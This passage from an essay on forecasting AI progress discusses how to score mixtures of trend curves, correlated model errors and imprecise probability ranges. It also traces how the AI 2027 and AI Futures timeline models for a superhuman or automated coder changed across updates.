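Adding the wide curve raises the penalty by less than 0.1 points when one of the two lines is about right and lowers it by 3 to 14 points when neither is. With a 10% weight on the wide curve, the mixture's penalty is always at most 2.3 points higher than the wide curve's. The drawbacks are that the forecast becomes vague in the tails and that the curve's width is purely a matter of judgement.

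### When every curve shares a mistake

Averaging models reduces only the errors that differ between them, so adding models has the same limit as adding correlated benchmarks. If every pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance of the average error never falls below r times the variance of a single model's error.

AI 2027's timelines model shows how a mixture can miss in this way. It mixed accelerating, steady and slowing growth in time horizons. With Lifland's median values, accelerating growth produced a superhuman coder in January 2027 and steady growth produced one in September 2028. In its December 2025 update, AI Futures Project replaced the model, and the new one gave December 2031, more than three years after the later of those dates. The project attributes the five-year gap between the accelerating version and the new model to four changes:

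| Change | Approximate delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of constants in the time-horizon trend | 1 year | Parameter |
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | 2 years | Structural, partly a coding error |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Input |
| Compute for experiments now limits software progress | 1 year | Structural |

The old model implicitly assumed that software research doesn't get harder as it advances. Every curve in the mixture shared that assumption, so reweighting the curves could not have corrected for it. These are differences between two forecasts, not measured errors, since no superhuman coder has arrived. But they show that a forecaster should look for missing uncertainty in the equations that all the components share.

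### Has the extra width been earned?

Any forecaster can avoid surprises by widening every forecast, so the grader has to check that the added width was justified. After a large miss, comparing the mixture with the original line is too easy a test. A better baseline is the original line made as wide as the mixture, with no theory about where the surprise would come from. A bell curve centred on 3.0 doublings with the mixture's standard deviation of 1.28 has a log penalty of 2.1 at an outcome of 4.75 and 1.2 at 3.0. The mixture's penalties are 1.5 and 0.9. Most of its advantage over the original line at 4.75 therefore came from width alone, and the choice of a faster line added 0.6 points.

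The mixture's 90% interval is 2.15 doublings wider than the old line's, which adds 2.15 points to its interval score on each forecast. Each doubling by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 points. The extra width therefore improves the average score if it reduces the average miss by more than 2.15/20, or 0.11 doublings per forecast. The old line missed by 0.93 doublings in November 2026, so preventing one miss of that size in every eight or nine forecasts is enough.

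Coverage of 90% intervals is a poor test of whether a forecaster's intervals are too wide. Suppose a forecaster publishes bell curves with twice the correct standard deviation. The 90% intervals will contain 99.9% of outcomes, but a calibrated forecaster also has a 12% chance of no misses in twenty. The 50% intervals are a better test, since they will contain 82% of outcomes. A calibrated forecaster gets 15 or more hits out of twenty only 2% of the time, while the forecaster with the doubled standard deviation does so 87% of the time. The grader should therefore check the central intervals for excess width and the outer ones for overconfidence, and report the average width, or sharpness, beside the coverage. These figures assume the outcomes are independent, so twenty intervals provide much less evidence if the outcomes share a cause.

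A forecaster has to record the weights, components and widths, with a date, before the outcome is known. A grader can sometimes build a fair test from what others published. The three forecasts based on METR's January 2026 doubling times missed by 0.5, 0.4 and 1.7 doublings. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for each, their log penalties are 0.7, 0.5 and 6.0. An equal mixture of the three gets 1.0, slightly worse than the two good forecasts and far better than the bad one. Nobody picked these trend lines after seeing the result, although the equal weights and the standard deviation are a grader's choice. This test and the test of the March 2025 forecast both use the November figure as the outcome, so they are not independent evidence for mixtures.

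### Forecasters who give a set instead of a distribution

Some forecasters refuse to choose weights. The reanalysis of METR's data published four curves without saying how likely each was. The straight and saturating curves imply a chance near 0% of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027, and the accelerating curve implies about 50%. A reader who takes all four seriously has an imprecise forecast, a range from near 0% to about 50% with no view on where in it the probability lies. This differs from a forecast that attaches weights to possible probabilities, but it is just as hard to score.

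Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, tried a natural extension of the Brier score. The forecaster states a lower probability p and an upper probability q for an event. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the rule always uses the more favourable end of the range. A range from 0% to 50% gets a penalty of 0.25 if the one-month horizon arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't. A range from 0% to 100% gets 0 either way, which is the best possible score for a forecast that gives no information.

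They responded by comparing a forecast only with other forecasts that are at least as precise. That prevents the empty forecast from winning, but it doesn't make the rule reward honesty. They also proved that no real-valued score for imprecise forecasts is strictly proper.

A score that changes smoothly with the forecast can't give forecasters a reason to report every probability interval honestly. An interval takes two numbers to describe, p and q, but its penalty if the event happens is a single number. Some pair of different intervals must therefore get the same penalty if the event happens, because a two-dimensional region can't be mapped smoothly onto a line without overlaps. If those two intervals also get the same penalty when the event doesn't happen, the score can't distinguish them. If they get different penalties, one interval is never worse than the other and sometimes better,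 so a forecaster whose true forecast is the worse one has no reason to report it.

Seidenfeld and colleagues' own solution is a score made of several numbers in order, where a later number counts only if the earlier ones tie. It is strictly proper for forecasters who follow certain decision rules, such as choosing the report with the best worst-case expected score. But such scores can't be averaged across questions as ordinary penalties can.

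Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, keep a single-number score but drop the theorem's requirement that forecasters regard their own belief as the only rational one. In their example, one person thinks the chance of rain is 0.9 and another 0.901, and it seems too demanding to require each to find the other irrational. They require only that forecasters don't expect a different report to score better than their own. A grader can use such a rule, but it will leave some forecasters indifferent between reporting the range they believe and reporting another one. The philosopher Jim Joyce would keep the stricter requirement and give up the single number. Others, according to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, take the theorem as a reason to reject imprecise beliefs altogether.

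Another reply, in Singh, Chau and Muandet's *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025), brings in the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker has to reduce a range to something usable, for example by averaging it or planning for the worst case. Forecasters who know which rule the decision-maker will use can evaluate their own doubt, but they need to be truthful only about the part of the range that the rule uses. So the decision-maker announces only the probability of using each rule and draws one at random. Under a proper score randomized in this way, forecasters do best by reporting the whole range honestly.

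The method depends on forecasters accepting the decision-maker's rule for settling their own uncertainty, and the lottery adds noise to scores that already rest on few outcomes. It also recovers only the outer limits of the set. Under the method's definition, a forecaster who thinks the chance is either 10% or 40% has given the same forecast as one who allows anything in between. For AI trends, it is simpler to score each curve separately as a conditional forecast, then score an equal-weight mixture of the curves and label the mixture as the grader's construction.

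### What AI forecasters do now

Few published forecasts of advanced AI use any of these methods formally. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues found that compute-based models are extremely sensitive to their constants, and that modest changes in an assumption about the brain's efficiency can shift the biological anchors model's dates by decades. Neither that model nor Davidson's successor had been systematically and independently replicated. Sarma and colleagues recommend building competing models with different structural assumptions, keeping a shared record of each model's assumptions, and having teams try to construct scenarios in which a forecast fails. They consider specific timeline predictions a weak signal and trends in compute a strong one.

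The review treats the move towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and models as stronger evidence because the methods are independent. But it also warns that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors, and raises the possibility that the apparent convergence reflects shared blind spots. These problems limit how much evidence the agreement can add. Surveys and markets also react to the same published models and charts, so some of the agreement is probably repetition.

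The AI Futures Model, which succeeded the AI 2027 models, has handled structural uncertainty differently in each version. The December 2025 version was a single model with distributions for its constants, anchored to METR's time horizons. The AI Futures Project reports that replacing accelerating growth in time horizons with steady growth, while keeping Daniel Kokotajlo's other settings fixed, delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. With steady growth and a faster doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030. Kokotajlo widened the result by hand, keeping his median but giving more probability to a drastic speed-up by the end of 2026 (9%) and to no human-level AI by 2050 (6%).

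Three months later, AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Nearly all of the change came from new data and revised constants. Kokotajlo shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one, because a new system, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The shorter required horizon removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. Nobody can measure the required horizon yet, so a forecaster can respond to a surprise by revising this constant when the problem may be the model's structure.

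By the next update the project had turned to a mixture. AI Futures added two ways of estimating when the automated coder arrives, one from company revenue and one from how much AI speeds up coding, and each forecaster chose weights for the three. The simplest version of the coding method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If coding is now U times as fast as without AI, the automated coder needs a speed-up of U*, and the doubling time is T, the wait is

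$$T\,\log_2\frac{U^*-1}{U-1}$$

With Kokotajlo's medians of 2 for U, 20 for U* and five months for T, the wait is 21 months. Raising U* to 32, the figure from the full model, adds only about four months to the wait, but lowering U to 1.04, which he considers roughly a lower bound, lengthens it to 44 months. The switch therefore replaced a large uncertainty about the curve's shape with a large uncertainty about the present-day value of U, which better studies can reduce.

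All three methods gave similar dates, so Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. How much confidence the agreement justifies depends on how independent the methods are. Suppose each date has a standard deviation of 18 months. If the errors were independent, the average of the three would have a standard deviation of 10 months. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be 17. The methods use the same forecast of effective compute and differ only in how they estimate the amount an automated coder requires, and the same people chose the constants. They acknowledge in the update that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views. They tried not to look at results while choosing the constants, but Lifland saw the output of the simple coding model before setting his. The correlation is therefore likely to be well above zero, which makes the agreement weak grounds for narrowing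 the forecast.

The forecasters also allow for errors that the model doesn't contain. Lifland moved his dates later to account for unknown mistakes, but by less than he had with the AI 2027 model, because the new model had been tested more. Brendan Halstead thought the model's probabilities for an automated coder, 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Giving 20% weight to a "none of these" component, which assigns a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035, would produce the same change. Under the log score, Halstead's adjustment for 2030 lowers the expected penalty if the chance of no automated coder by then is above about 35%. For 2035, the threshold is about 15%.

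Since that update, all the project's forecasts have been conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. A government slowdown would therefore void them, and Halstead's extra probability of a late date does not account for one.
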